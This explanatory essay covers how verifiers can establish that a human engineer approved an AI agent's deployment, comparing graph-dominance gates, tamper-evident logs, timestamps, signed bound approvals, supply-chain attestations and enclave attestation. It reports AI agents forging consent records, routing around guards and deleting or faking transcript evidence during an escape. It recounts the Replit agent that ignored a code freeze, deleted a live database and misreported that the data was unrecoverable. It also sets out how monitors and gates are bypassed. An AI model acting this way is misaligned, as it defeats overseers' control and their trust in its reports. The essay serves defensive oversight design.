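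The 100% is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. Some of the airline and retail rules require the customer's explicit consent before an action. To represent this consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed", which the agent calls itself and which only records the approval in the history. A rule that requires this call before a refund can therefore be satisfied even if the customer never agreed, because the checker examines tool calls and stored data, not the conversation. The proof covers the order of the recorded events, including the agent's own report that the customer consented.

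### States that carry their history and states that hide it

Engineers can design a state to record part of its history, as they did with the extra stored value. They could handle the emergency route the same way. If the deployment service labels every emergency deployment, the single node "deployed" becomes two, "deployed normally" and "deployed in an emergency". "Approved" again dominates "deployed normally", and the company keeps its emergency command. A verifier who finds an emergency label knows that the usual proof doesn't apply to that patch.

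Computer scientists sometimes want the reverse, a result that doesn't reveal how it was reached. The stored form of a *history-independent* data structure depends only on its present contents, so any two sequences of operations that produce the same contents leave the same bytes in memory (or, if the structure uses random choices, the same probabilities for each arrangement). A list always kept in alphabetical order is a simple example. Adding Ann and then Bob gives the same list as adding Bob, Carl and Ann and then deleting Carl. A list kept in order of arrival would reveal who came first. Storing ballots this way would be a serious fault in a voting machine, because someone who had watched the queue could match ballots to voters.

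With a history-independent structure, the likelihood ratio between two histories that produce the same contents is exactly 1, so even a perfect copy of the memory would not help a verifier decide between them. Code on a server is often nearly history-independent. Many software teams try to make their builds reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same program byte for byte, so that outsiders can check that a program comes from its published source. A reproducible build of the timeout patch is identical whether or not an engineer approved the patch.

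Git, which most programmers use to keep versions of their code, contains both designs. It computes one hash from the files alone, so two teams that arrive at the same files by different edits get the same value. It computes another hash for each saved version, or commit, from those files together with the author, the message and the hash of the previous version, so teams with different histories get different commit hashes. But a commit includes only the history that somebody recorded. An agent could write a commit message that mentions an approval, and Git would hash it whether or not the approval happened.

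A company can therefore decide how much its end states reveal about the past. If it wants the deployed system to show that an engineer approved the patch, it has to add something for that purpose, and the code will work equally well without that addition.

### What the system must guarantee

The running code proves that the engineer approved it only if the company has a complete list of the routes into production, a gate that every route passes through, and an approval mark that only the engineer can produce. A signature can serve as that mark if the agent can't use the engineer's key. The complete list and the gate are harder to establish than the graph suggests.

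The company doesn't have to list every path to "deployed", which would require foreseeing everything an agent might try. Every path ends with an arrow into that node, so the company only needs to know all the arrows that enter it. If the only one comes from "approved", then "approved" dominates "deployed" however complicated the rest of the graph is. *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses this approach for cloud systems. Agents hold no standing permission to change anything, and every interface that can make a change rejects all credentials except those of one broker, which first checks that the action has a valid certificate. The company then only has to work out who or what can write to the production servers. That may still include administrators, backup software and the cloud provider, and permissions can be broader than expected, as Amazon said the employee's were in the Kiro outage.

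The gate's position determines which of these routes it covers. Many monitors, including those that Xiao and colleagues tested, check the calls that an agent makes to its tools. *Kairos* argues that such monitors see only the actions an agent declares. For example, an agent might call a general-purpose tool to "run the tests" with a test script that also copies files to the production server. The monitor in *Kairos* sits on the host machine and intercepts everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment, so its coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent used. This still requires the isolation to have no holes. The monitor also has less direct information about what the agent is trying to do, and must often infer it from network traffic and file changes.

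Agents look for other routes when a gate stops them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, discusses a τ-bench experiment in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on one study and needs replication. Xiao and colleagues' far better results suggest that much depends on the rules and on what the agent is told after a refusal. Even so, a company can't treat an unguarded route as harmless just because agents have never needed it.

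Even a mathematical proof depends on these conditions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored agent follows its rules whatever actions the language model proposes, but the proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant effect and correctly identifies each one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which defines when a system may release a high-risk action, states that complete mediation and the exclusion of other execution paths "remain deployment assumptions". In both cases, the engineers who install the system have to make the assumptions true.

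A proof applies to a model of the system. The deletion test shows that, in the model, every history ending in "deployed" contains "approved". This carries over to the real system only if the model includes every history ending in "deployed" that the real system allows. An extra arrow in the graph may make the test report a route that nobody can take, and an engineer wastes an hour on a false alarm. A missing arrow is more serious, because the test may pass while the agent deploys patches without approval. Checking the same graph again, even with a better algorithm, gives the same wrong answer.

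A model of a workflow can be wrong even when software draws it. For one of the four frameworks, Xavier and colleagues' program recognises a human step by looking for words such as "human" in its name. It misses an approval step called "sign_off" and reports a route around approval that doesn't exist, which is a harmless error. But it would also accept a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically. The program found every step and connection in 27 small test cases, but Xavier and colleagues have not yet measured how well it handles the variety of real workflows. Some frameworks also let agents change the graph while they run, and a proof about the original graph doesn't cover those changes.

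The rules can be wrong as well as the routes. Xiao and colleagues replayed their SOPBench rules over 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something unsafe, and the rules caught about 75% of them. Correcting the monitor's most important reading of events raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the missed runs to requirements that their rules didn't cover. Writing better rules is difficult to automate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models kept the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time when translating ordinary language into a formal planning language. Kamath and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, in which the rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from a retail policy gave the same scores as their own.

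Even a correct model describes the system at only one time. The agent deployed the timeout patch in March. A verifier who examines it in December can read the gate's current settings and confirm that every route into production now passes through "approved". But an administrator might have briefly switched the gate off in March to let the patch through, and the servers and settings would look the same in December either way. The current settings are another end state, so they can't prove how the gate was set when the agent deployed the patch.

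## The view that only a protected record can show it

If the gate's settings in December can't show what they were in March, the verifier needs evidence from March. Many security researchers therefore want a program to write a record while the agent is working, and they focus on protecting that record from anyone who might later want to change it.

A paper record has some protection against tampering. Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) begins with the laboratory notebook, in which an inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves no page blank and has a notary stamp the book regularly. A forger would leave traces on the paper, and an outsider has already seen the pages, whereas someone can alter a digital file without leaving any trace.

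Agents may also interfere with their own records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security evaluation. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents shouldn't depend only on records the agents can reach.

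### Chaining the entries together

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. It is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. In a hash chain, the logger computes a *link* for each entry by hashing the entry together with the previous link:

link₁ = H(entry₁)
link₂ = H(entry₂ ‖ link₁)
link₃ = H(entry₃ ‖ link₂)

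where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Suppose the engineer rejected the timeout patch, the agent deployed it anyway, and after an outage a manager changes "rejects" to "approves" in the log. The links below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Original link | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent submits patch | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | engineer ~~rejects~~ approves patch | 5d09 | 91c6 |
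| 3 | agent deploys patch | e27b | 38fa |

A verifier who recomputes the second link gets 91c6, but the log still contains 5d09, so the edit is obvious. The manager can replace 5d09 with 91c6, but then the third link is wrong, because the logger computed it from 5d09. If the manager replaces that one too, the whole chain is consistent again, after only two hash computations.

But the manager can't make the edited chain end in e27b, so anyone who copied that last link before the edit can detect the change. A chain that never leaves the company's server therefore gives little protection against the company.

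### Signatures and disposable keys

Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the logger signs each link, the manager also needs the logger's key, though the company may well hold it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. It cautions that a signature proves only that the organisation committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. This still has some value, since a company can't easily disown a signed log it has handed over.

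*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers what happens when an attacker captures the logging machine and everything on it. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses A₀ to compute an authentication code for the first entry's link. It then computes the next key, A₁ = H(A₀), where H is a hash function, and erases A₀. It uses A₁ for the second entry, and so on. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, so the attacker can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and check all the codes.

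The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a paper printout. They also say that no security measure can protect entries written after the break-in, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs. Their scheme suits a machine that is secure at first and compromised later. A company willing to invent approvals controls its logger from the first entry, so the scheme would not stop it from logging false ones.

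### Timestamps from outside

A timestamping service can add a date that the company doesn't choose. The company sends only a hash of the document, so the service never sees the document itself. The service adds the time to the hash, signs the result and returns it. However, the service could conspire with a customer to sign a false date.

To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta link the certificates. Each one contains the hash and time from the previous customer's request, and each customer learns who made the next request. To back-date an approval to 14:31, the service would have to insert the approval's hash into the certificates it issued just after 14:31, which other customers already have. To date a document in the future, it would need hashes from requests that have not yet arrived. The service could still fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who checks.

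Their other scheme needs no central service. A random number generator, seeded with the document's hash, picks *k* other users, who must each sign the time. If a fraction ε of users are dishonest, a forger has to try about ε⁻ᵏ variants of the document before the generator picks only dishonest users. With a tenth of users dishonest and *k* = 10, that is about ten billion attempts.

Publishing a hash widely makes it even harder to change. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). A forger would have to replace newspapers in libraries worldwide to alter that record.

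A timestamp can remain valid after the hash function behind it is broken. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that the owner can renew a timestamp by using a newer method to stamp the document and its old certificate together, before anyone breaks the old method. Haber and Stornetta had originally proposed stamping only the certificate. That fails if someone learns to find two documents with the same hash, because the old certificate would then match both documents.

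### Short proofs from Merkle trees

Checking a long chain is slow. If an approval is near the start of a log of 1,048,576 entries, a verifier who holds only the last link has to recompute every link after it. Even with entries of just 32 bytes, that means obtaining about 34 MB of data. Bayer and colleagues solved this with a tree of hashes, a structure that Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of encryption keys. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, the logger computes

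h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the logger sends the entry and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, then combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the result with a root obtained earlier. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

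A *consistency proof* shows that a log has gained entries without changing the old ones. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had four entries and it now has eight. The logger sends h₅₆₇₈, the combined hash of the four new entries, and the verifier computes H(old root ‖ h₅₆₇₈). If this equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

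Crosby and Wallach built a logger that produces both kinds of proof and described it in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, it could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with 3 KB of data, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. It handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. A company with 50 deployments a day would need very little computing power or storage to run it.

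### Checkpoints and Certificate Transparency

A *checkpoint* is a signed root together with the number of entries it covers. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger may be completely dishonest, so they rely on auditors who collect checkpoints and demand proofs. A dishonest company could keep two logs, showing the regulator one that includes the engineer's approval and its own staff one that doesn't. Each log would pass every check on its own. Somebody would detect the fraud only by comparing checkpoints from both logs, since the company can't produce a proof that the two are consistent.

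Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, before there is time to collude with the logger's operator. They also assume that at least one auditor is honest. If the operator knows that nobody will audit an entry, the operator can change it without being caught, however sound the log's cryptography is.

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates signed by a certificate authority. If an authority issues a false certificate, by mistake or under attack, an impostor can pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency places certificates in public, append-only logs built as Merkle trees. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), these are the trees that Crosby and Wallach describe. Chrome and Safari reject publicly issued certificates that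 lack signed promises from the operators of such logs to include them.

These logs don't check whether the bank asked for the certificate, so the bank has to watch them for certificates it doesn't recognise and object to those. For deployments, an engineer would have to regularly check the approval log for approvals in their name that they never gave. Otherwise, a false approval could go unnoticed for years, even in a perfectly protected log.

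### Showing that the approval came first

A chain shows the order in which the logger wrote its entries, which can differ from the order in which the events happened. The link for the deployment entry depends on the link for the approval entry, so the logger must have had the approval entry first. But an agent could deploy the patch at 14:00, write a false approval at 14:05 and record the deployment at 14:06.

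Timestamps from the company's own machines don't solve the problem, because whoever controls a machine can set its clock. Clocks can also be wrong without anyone tampering with them. Suppose the engineer approves the patch at 14:31 and the agent deploys it at 14:33. If the approval server's clock runs three minutes fast, the log records the approval at 14:34, and the agent appears to have broken the rule.

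An outside anchor is stronger evidence because an independent party dates or publishes the checkpoint, and the company can't change that date. But as Brömme explains, an anchor shows only that the record existed by the anchor time, which may be later than the event. If a record of an approval has an anchor dated 15:00, the engineer may have approved the patch at 14:31 or at 14:59, or somebody may have invented the approval at 14:58. Haber and Stornetta likewise point out that if any amount of time can pass before any document is stamped, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated it.

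To show that something happened *after* a given moment, it has to contain information that nobody could have predicted before then, as Bayer and colleagues point out. The two bounds together can establish the order:

approval recorded ≤ anchor for the approval ≤ deployment

The anchor guarantees the first inequality. To guarantee the second, the deployment service could require the anchor's signed receipt before installing a patch, and build that receipt into the installed package. Nobody could have predicted the receipt, so a package that contains it can't be older than the anchor. Haber and Stornetta suggest a similar arrangement for a telephone switch, which would need linking information from the previous call before it could handle the next.

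The method fails if the company anchors its log only once a day. The anchor then shows only that both records existed by midnight, and their order depends on the company's own numbering. Brömme suggests anchoring approvals and external tool calls individually or immediately, and grouping routine messages into batches. Fees or network delays may still put two separately sent records in the wrong order on a blockchain, so Brömme's design also gives events sequence numbers and links them by hash.

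### Designs for agents

Brömme's "black box", named after flight recorders, captures an event, puts it into a standard format, hashes it, anchors the hash outside the agents' environment and issues a certificate for it. An auditor can later hash the stored record again and compare the two hashes. The standard format is necessary because two programs may write the same approval with different spacing or field order, which gives different hashes. Brömme mainly describes a blockchain as the anchor, but says a timestamping service or public log could also work. The design is a proposal without an experimental evaluation.

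Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define what such a record should guarantee. In security, nonrepudiation means that a party can't later deny having acted. For *agent nonrepudiation*, one first chooses a rule D that selects the actions to account for, such as tool calls and file writes. For every such action, the record must contain an entry that ties together:

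- which agent acted
- the inputs and outputs at the time
- the action's place in the order of events.

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or alter any of these without a verifier detecting it and finding the altered entry.

Keita and Homan add that the logger must commit an entry for each selected action before that action takes effect. Instructing the agent to log its own actions isn't enough. In graph terms, "logged" must dominate "took effect", meaning that every path to "took effect" passes through "logged". This guarantee therefore also depends on knowing every route by which the agent can act.

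Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, is designed to meet the definition with a hash chain. An outside service signs the first entry, which fixes D. A hook then records each selected tool call before it runs, and the service signs the last link when the session closes. Someone who controlled the machine might rebuild the chain before the final signature, unless links were also sent off the machine during the session. Keita and Homan concede that software of this kind can't withstand a compromised operating system.

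Such a record can prove that an approval tool returned "approved", but not that a person agreed. A response from the "action_confirmed" tool in Kamath and colleagues' tests didn't show that either. To connect the answer to the engineer, the verifier needs a record from the system where the engineer made the decision.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts the record in a separate component that holds the agent's credentials and must sign every call that uses them. The component logs each call, including whether someone approved or denied an extra check, and signs the entry with a key the agent doesn't have. Each signed call also carries the latest link of the log's chain, so every service the agent contacts receives a checkpoint. An operator could rewrite the log unnoticed only if all those services cooperated. An administrator can still switch the component off, but a regular signed signal makes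 the gap visible. Local file edits need no credentials, so the design labels them as reported by the agent's own software.

### The state of the standards

Two standards for AI logging are still being developed. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June 2026 that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had become a final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The international standard supplies technical groundwork, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

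The listing for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's logging duties begin for Annex III systems. To speed up its AI standards, CEN-CENELEC allows drafts to skip the last formal vote if the comment stage ends favourably (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

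The European draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". A hash chain provides neither, since it shows only that nobody has changed the entries. The draft focuses mainly on whether an authority can reconstruct how the system was functioning and check that it stayed within its intended purpose. Its section on the people who review results covers only remote biometric identification. But it counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, so a company could log that an approval was due but not given.

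The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is at an earlier stage. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that the services an agent contacts should sign receipts for the agent's actions, cites two IETF drafts from 2026. One is a working group's draft on receipts from public logs, and the other is an individual's submission on signed receipts for access decisions between machines. Such drafts are working documents with no formal status as standards.

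### What a verified log establishes

Suppose nobody has broken the hash function, the company doesn't control the keys that sign the checkpoints, and at least one honest outsider has kept a checkpoint and compared it with others. If the log then passes its checks, its entries existed in their present form by the time of that checkpoint, and the logger put them in their present order. Nobody can have changed a rejection to an approval after the checkpoint, but the agent may have deployed the patch without asking and logged a false approval before it. The agent may also have left an action out, which, as Zhao notes, can leave its log unchanged.

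How useful the protection is therefore depends on when people or agents forge approvals. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has the knowledge or the motive to alter it until long after its creation. The log that the manager changed after an outage is a good example, because the manager had no motive to alter it until the outage. But an agent that skips a review has a reason to invent the approval immediately.

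Suppose that 99% of reviewed deployments have an approval in the log. Of the unreviewed deployments, 1% have a false approval logged at the time of deployment, and another 4% get one later, after something goes wrong. In an unprotected log, the likelihood ratio for an approval is 0.99 ÷ 0.05, or about 20. If a protected log exposes all the later forgeries, the ratio rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. Starting from odds of 19 to 1 that a review took place, the verifier reaches about 376 to 1 with the unprotected log and 1,881 to 1 with the protected one. More frequent checkpoints won't remove the 1% of false approvals logged at deployment, because those entries were already false when the logger received them. To keep them out, the company has to prevent the agent from producing a valid approval.

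## The view that each action should carry proof of its own approval

An agent can fake an approval only if it can write something that the company accepts as one. If the company accepts only approvals signed with a key that the engineer holds, the agent can't fake one by writing to the log. Some researchers therefore want every action to come with its own signed evidence, which the system checks before acting and a verifier can check again later. The verifier still has to trust the company's own deployment service in the simplest design, and in the others mainly the platform that hosts the code, the maker of a chip, or the people who translated a policy into mathematics.

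### Signing one exact action

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although its user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists three gaps in the safeguards: the freeze existed only as words that the model could ignore, one credential opened both the test and live systems, and nobody saw the exact command before it ran. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

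The slides recommend a bound approval, for which the agent first prepares a full description of the action without carrying it out. For the timeout patch, the approval might cover these entries, with invented hashes cut short:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | deploy to the payment service |
| Code now running | 41b0 |
| Code after the patch | 7c1e |
| Approval expires | 14:46 |
| Single-use number | 9f3a |

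At 14:31 the engineer reads the patch and signs a hash of all five entries with a private key. At 14:33 the agent asks the deployment service to install the code. The service verifies the signature, hashes the code it received and compares the result with 7c1e. It also checks that the 15-minute limit has not passed, that nobody has used 9f3a before, and that the servers still run 41b0. If every check passes, it marks 9f3a as used and installs the code. The 15-minute limit comes from UT Austin's sample program, which identifies the approver by login. An advantage of using a signature is that outsiders can check it too.

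Now suppose that at 14:32 the agent changes the timeout from 30 seconds to 300. The new code has a different hash, so the service refuses it, and the agent has to prepare a new description and ask again. The other checks stop other kinds of misuse:

| What happens after the engineer signs | Why the service refuses |
|---|---|
| The agent changes 30 seconds to 300 | The code no longer matches 7c1e |
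| The agent sends the code to another service | The approval covers only the payment service |
| The agent waits until 15:00 | The approval expired at 14:46 |
| The agent deploys the code a second time | The service has already used up 9f3a |
| A colleague deploys another change first | The servers no longer run 41b0 |

The single-use number fixes a flaw in the temporal rules, which let an approval from March cover a redeployment in June. The check on the running code addresses the problem in Deng and colleagues' bank test, where agents made a transfer after the account balance on which the approval was based had changed.

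These checks are easy to get slightly wrong. If the service relies on the agent's claim that the code hashes to 7c1e, the agent can send anything. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for clearing agents' actions in advance, hashes the final message again just before sending it. If two copies of an agent present the same approval at the same moment, a service might find its number unused both times. *ZeroGate* checks the number and marks it as used in a single database transaction, so only one copy can succeed. Its receipt shows when the gate admitted an action, which may differ from when the action took effect.

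### What the signature covers

EU payment law already requires a bound approval, called "dynamic linking", for many online payments. The chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires the payer to know the amount and the payee, and the authentication code to be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must also match the original amount and payee, so a thief can't reuse it to send the money elsewhere.

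Anything outside the signed description can still change. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines cryptocurrency payments for agents, and in its sample 86.8% used a form that anyone with the signature can redeem. If the signature fixes the payee and the amount, the holder can't divert the money, but can choose when to settle the payment before the authorisation expires. Similarly, an engineer who signs an approval valid for a week lets the agent choose to deploy on Friday night, when nobody is watching the payment service. A short expiry gives the agent less choice about when to deploy.

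The engineer also can't read a hash. In *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for approving transactions, the person approves a hash and "not a screen", and approving one hash never counts as approving another. But the engineer can only look at a screen, and if the agent controls it, the agent can show a timeout of 30 seconds next to a request to sign the hash of code that sets it to 300. The European Banking Authority made a related point when it told an industry group that banks may generate the authentication code away from the payer's device but must protect both the code and the information the payer sees. For a deployment, the verifier has to trust the software that displayed the patch and computed its hash.

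### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A bound approval is useful only if the agent has no other way to deploy. Many agents hold a password or access token for the services they use, and can act again and again with it. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, cite an audit of 17,022 published agent skills (add-on instructions and code for agents), in which 520 leaked credentials in an exploitable and lasting way. Their protocol gives the credential to a separate program called the custodian, and works as follows:

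1. The agent proposes one exact operation, such as installing the code 7c1e.
2. The engineer reviews it and signs a hash of the operation together with a fresh value from the custodian.
3. Along with the signature, the engineer's device sends a key that unlocks the stored credential.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the credential, carries out the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

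An ordinary gate is able to deploy without an approval but is programmed not to. Here the stored credential stays encrypted until the engineer's device supplies the key, so an attacker who copies the custodian's disk can't use it to deploy. The custodian does see the credential while it works, and a dishonest one could keep a copy. Yu and colleagues prove six of their seven security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions, and say that the seventh, protecting the credential in the custodian's memory, needs special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, so a bound approval mostly takes up the engineer's time.

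A verifier who checks a signed approval of 7c1e in December can conclude that somebody used the engineer's private key to approve that exact code. The date of the approval is less certain, because the engineer could sign a description dated March after an outage in November. To show that the approval came before deployment, the verifier needs an outside timestamp or has to trust that the deployment service refused unsigned code.

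Even so, signatures reduce the false approvals that a protected log can't detect. In the earlier example, 1% of unreviewed deployments had a false approval from the start, which limited the likelihood ratio to 99. If the agent can't access the engineer's key and signatures cut that share to 0.1%, the ratio rises to 990.

### Following the code from review to server

The engineer reads source code, but the servers usually run a program that a build server compiled from it. The two have different hashes, so a signature on 7c1e doesn't match anything a verifier finds on the servers. Somebody has to show how the build server got from that source to the running program.

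Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, designed a system for this. The owner of a software project signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files that may go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs a record, called a *link*, with the hashes of the actual inputs and outputs. For the timeout patch the records might look like this:

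| Step | Signed by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | the agent | source 41b0 | source 7c1e |
| Approve | the engineer | source 7c1e | none |
| Build | the build server | source 7c1e | program d40a |

Before installing d40a, the deployment service checks that the layout hasn't expired and that the project owner signed it. It also checks that each step has enough records signed with permitted keys, and that the hashes match from one step to the next. The layout can require extra inspections, such as opening the finished package to look for unexpected files. If the agent skips the engineer, the approval record is missing. If it adds a line to the code after the approval, the build server's input no longer matches what the engineer signed.

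Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 past attacks on software supply chains and judged that their three deployments of in-toto could have dealt with 83% to 100% of them. By 2019, companies including Datadog were using in-toto to protect more than 8,000 cloud deployments. The analysis assumes that developers' computers are secure and that no developer is hostile. The researchers treat a hostile developer like a stolen key.

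They also describe a *fake-check* attack, in which somebody with a stolen key signs for a step that never happened and that produces no files. Their example is a forged test result, but an approval also fits the description. If the build server misreports its output, another machine can compile 7c1e again and, if the build is reproducible, find that it doesn't produce d40a. The engineer's approval has no output, so nobody can check it by rerunning it. The layout can instead require two people to sign, so that an attacker needs two keys.

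The project owner's key matters even more, because someone who steals it can write a new layout without the approval step, and every check will pass. In the running example, the company is the project owner. A regulator who checks the records against whatever layout the company supplies learns that the company followed its own current rules, but still needs to know which layout was in force in March.

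### What the SLSA standard gives a verifier

SLSA is a specification that defines levels of protection for software supply chains. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage code. SLSA's *Source* requires the organisation to use version control at Level 1. At Level 2, the hosting platform must keep a reliable history and issue signed evidence about each new version. At Level 3, the platform must enforce the organisation's technical rules.

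Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of code from which the organisation makes its releases. One can upload the change and the other review it, or both can review it. They must review the final version, including anything that changed during the review. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except in well-understood automatic merges. The platform must also show reviewers clearly what the change would do.

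SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent that uploads a patch doesn't count as one of the two trusted people. On a strict reading, the rule in the running example falls short of Level 4 because it requires only one engineer. But an organisation may grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a program that updates software components. The robot's identity and code must be protected from tampering by anyone acting alone. SLSA lets the organisation decide whether a coding agent qualifies, so a verifier who sees Level 4 needs to ask whether the organisation has granted any exceptions.

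The verifier receives a signed summary, called a source verification summary attestation. It identifies the exact version of the code, the repository, the policy and the time of the check, and gives the result and the level reached. It should also list the branches that pointed to that version. The specification lists level values only up to Level 3, although its requirements go up to Level 4. None of the standard fields identifies the reviewers. More detailed attestations may identify them, but each platform chooses the format of those attestations. Whether the verifier can find out if the *named* engineer approved the timeout patch therefore depends on what the platform chose to record.

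In SLSA's *Source* guide to verification, the verifier first lists the hosting platforms it trusts, with their keys and the highest level to believe from each. One sample entry accepts a platform only up to Level 2, although the platform claims Level 3. The guide assumes that an attacker may add code to the repository but can't defeat the controls that the platform enforces. The verifier doesn't have to take the company's word about each review if the platform is independent of the company, but it does if the company runs the platform itself.

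SLSA also helps with the administrator who briefly switches off the gate in March. From Level 2 upwards, the platform has to issue evidence at the time of each change and include the controls in force at that point. If a control lapses, the organisation can't claim that the control ran continuously, and has to restart that claim from a later version. A verifier in December can therefore look up the evidence from March instead of inferring the settings from the current ones.

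### Evidence signed by hardware

A build server or hosting platform can sign a false statement if its operator changes the software. Some processors address this problem by running a program in a sealed area of memory called an *enclave*, which the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, and signing a statement that identifies the program. Such hardware is called a trusted execution environment.

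Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this for a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's responses or tool calls for safety. A developer may advertise a well-known guardrail and then not run it. Users can't look inside the service, and the developer may not want to publish the agent's instructions. The method lets the developer prove that the guardrail ran:

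1. The developer puts the guardrail into a published program *f*, through which everything entering or leaving the agent has to pass.
2. The hardware loads *f* into an enclave and computes a hash of it, the *measurement* m.
3. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
4. A user sends a message x, and *f* runs the agent under the guardrail to produce a response r.
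5. The program *f* computes d = H(x, r) and requests an attestation, a document containing m and d that the hardware platform signs with its own key.
6. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, checks the signature, and compares m and d with the program, message and response.

The measurement shows only what the machine loaded. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of attestation from a *proof of execution*, which shows that a particular function ran to the end on a given input and produced a given output. In Jin and colleagues' design, the hash d links the loaded code to a particular response. The user can read in the published code that *f* computes d only from a response that has gone through the guardrail.

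Jin and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in Amazon's cloud. Verification caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the attestation and all 100 changes to the response. The enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, or 34% on average. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18.5 times as much, mainly because an enclave has to hold everything in memory. A company with 50 deployments a day would hardly notice the delay or the expense, although a busy chatbot service might.

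Jin and colleagues are clear that proving the guardrail ran does not prove the response is safe. In their tests, the content guardrail missed 46% of unsafe messages, and an attestation would correctly show that it had run each time. Since the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also search for ways to get harmful responses past it. The private agent might exploit a flaw in *f* to run commands inside the enclave and skip the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to text instructions that can't run as code. The user also has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

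For the timeout patch, the company could run its approval gate, rather than a guardrail, in the enclave. The published program would hold the deployment credential, check the engineer's signature on 7c1e and then deploy. Its attestation would show that this gate, and not an altered copy, had accepted the signature. The verifier would still have to trust the hardware platform and the published code, but no longer the company's deployment service. The agent could still deploy without a signature if a copy of the credential existed outside the enclave.

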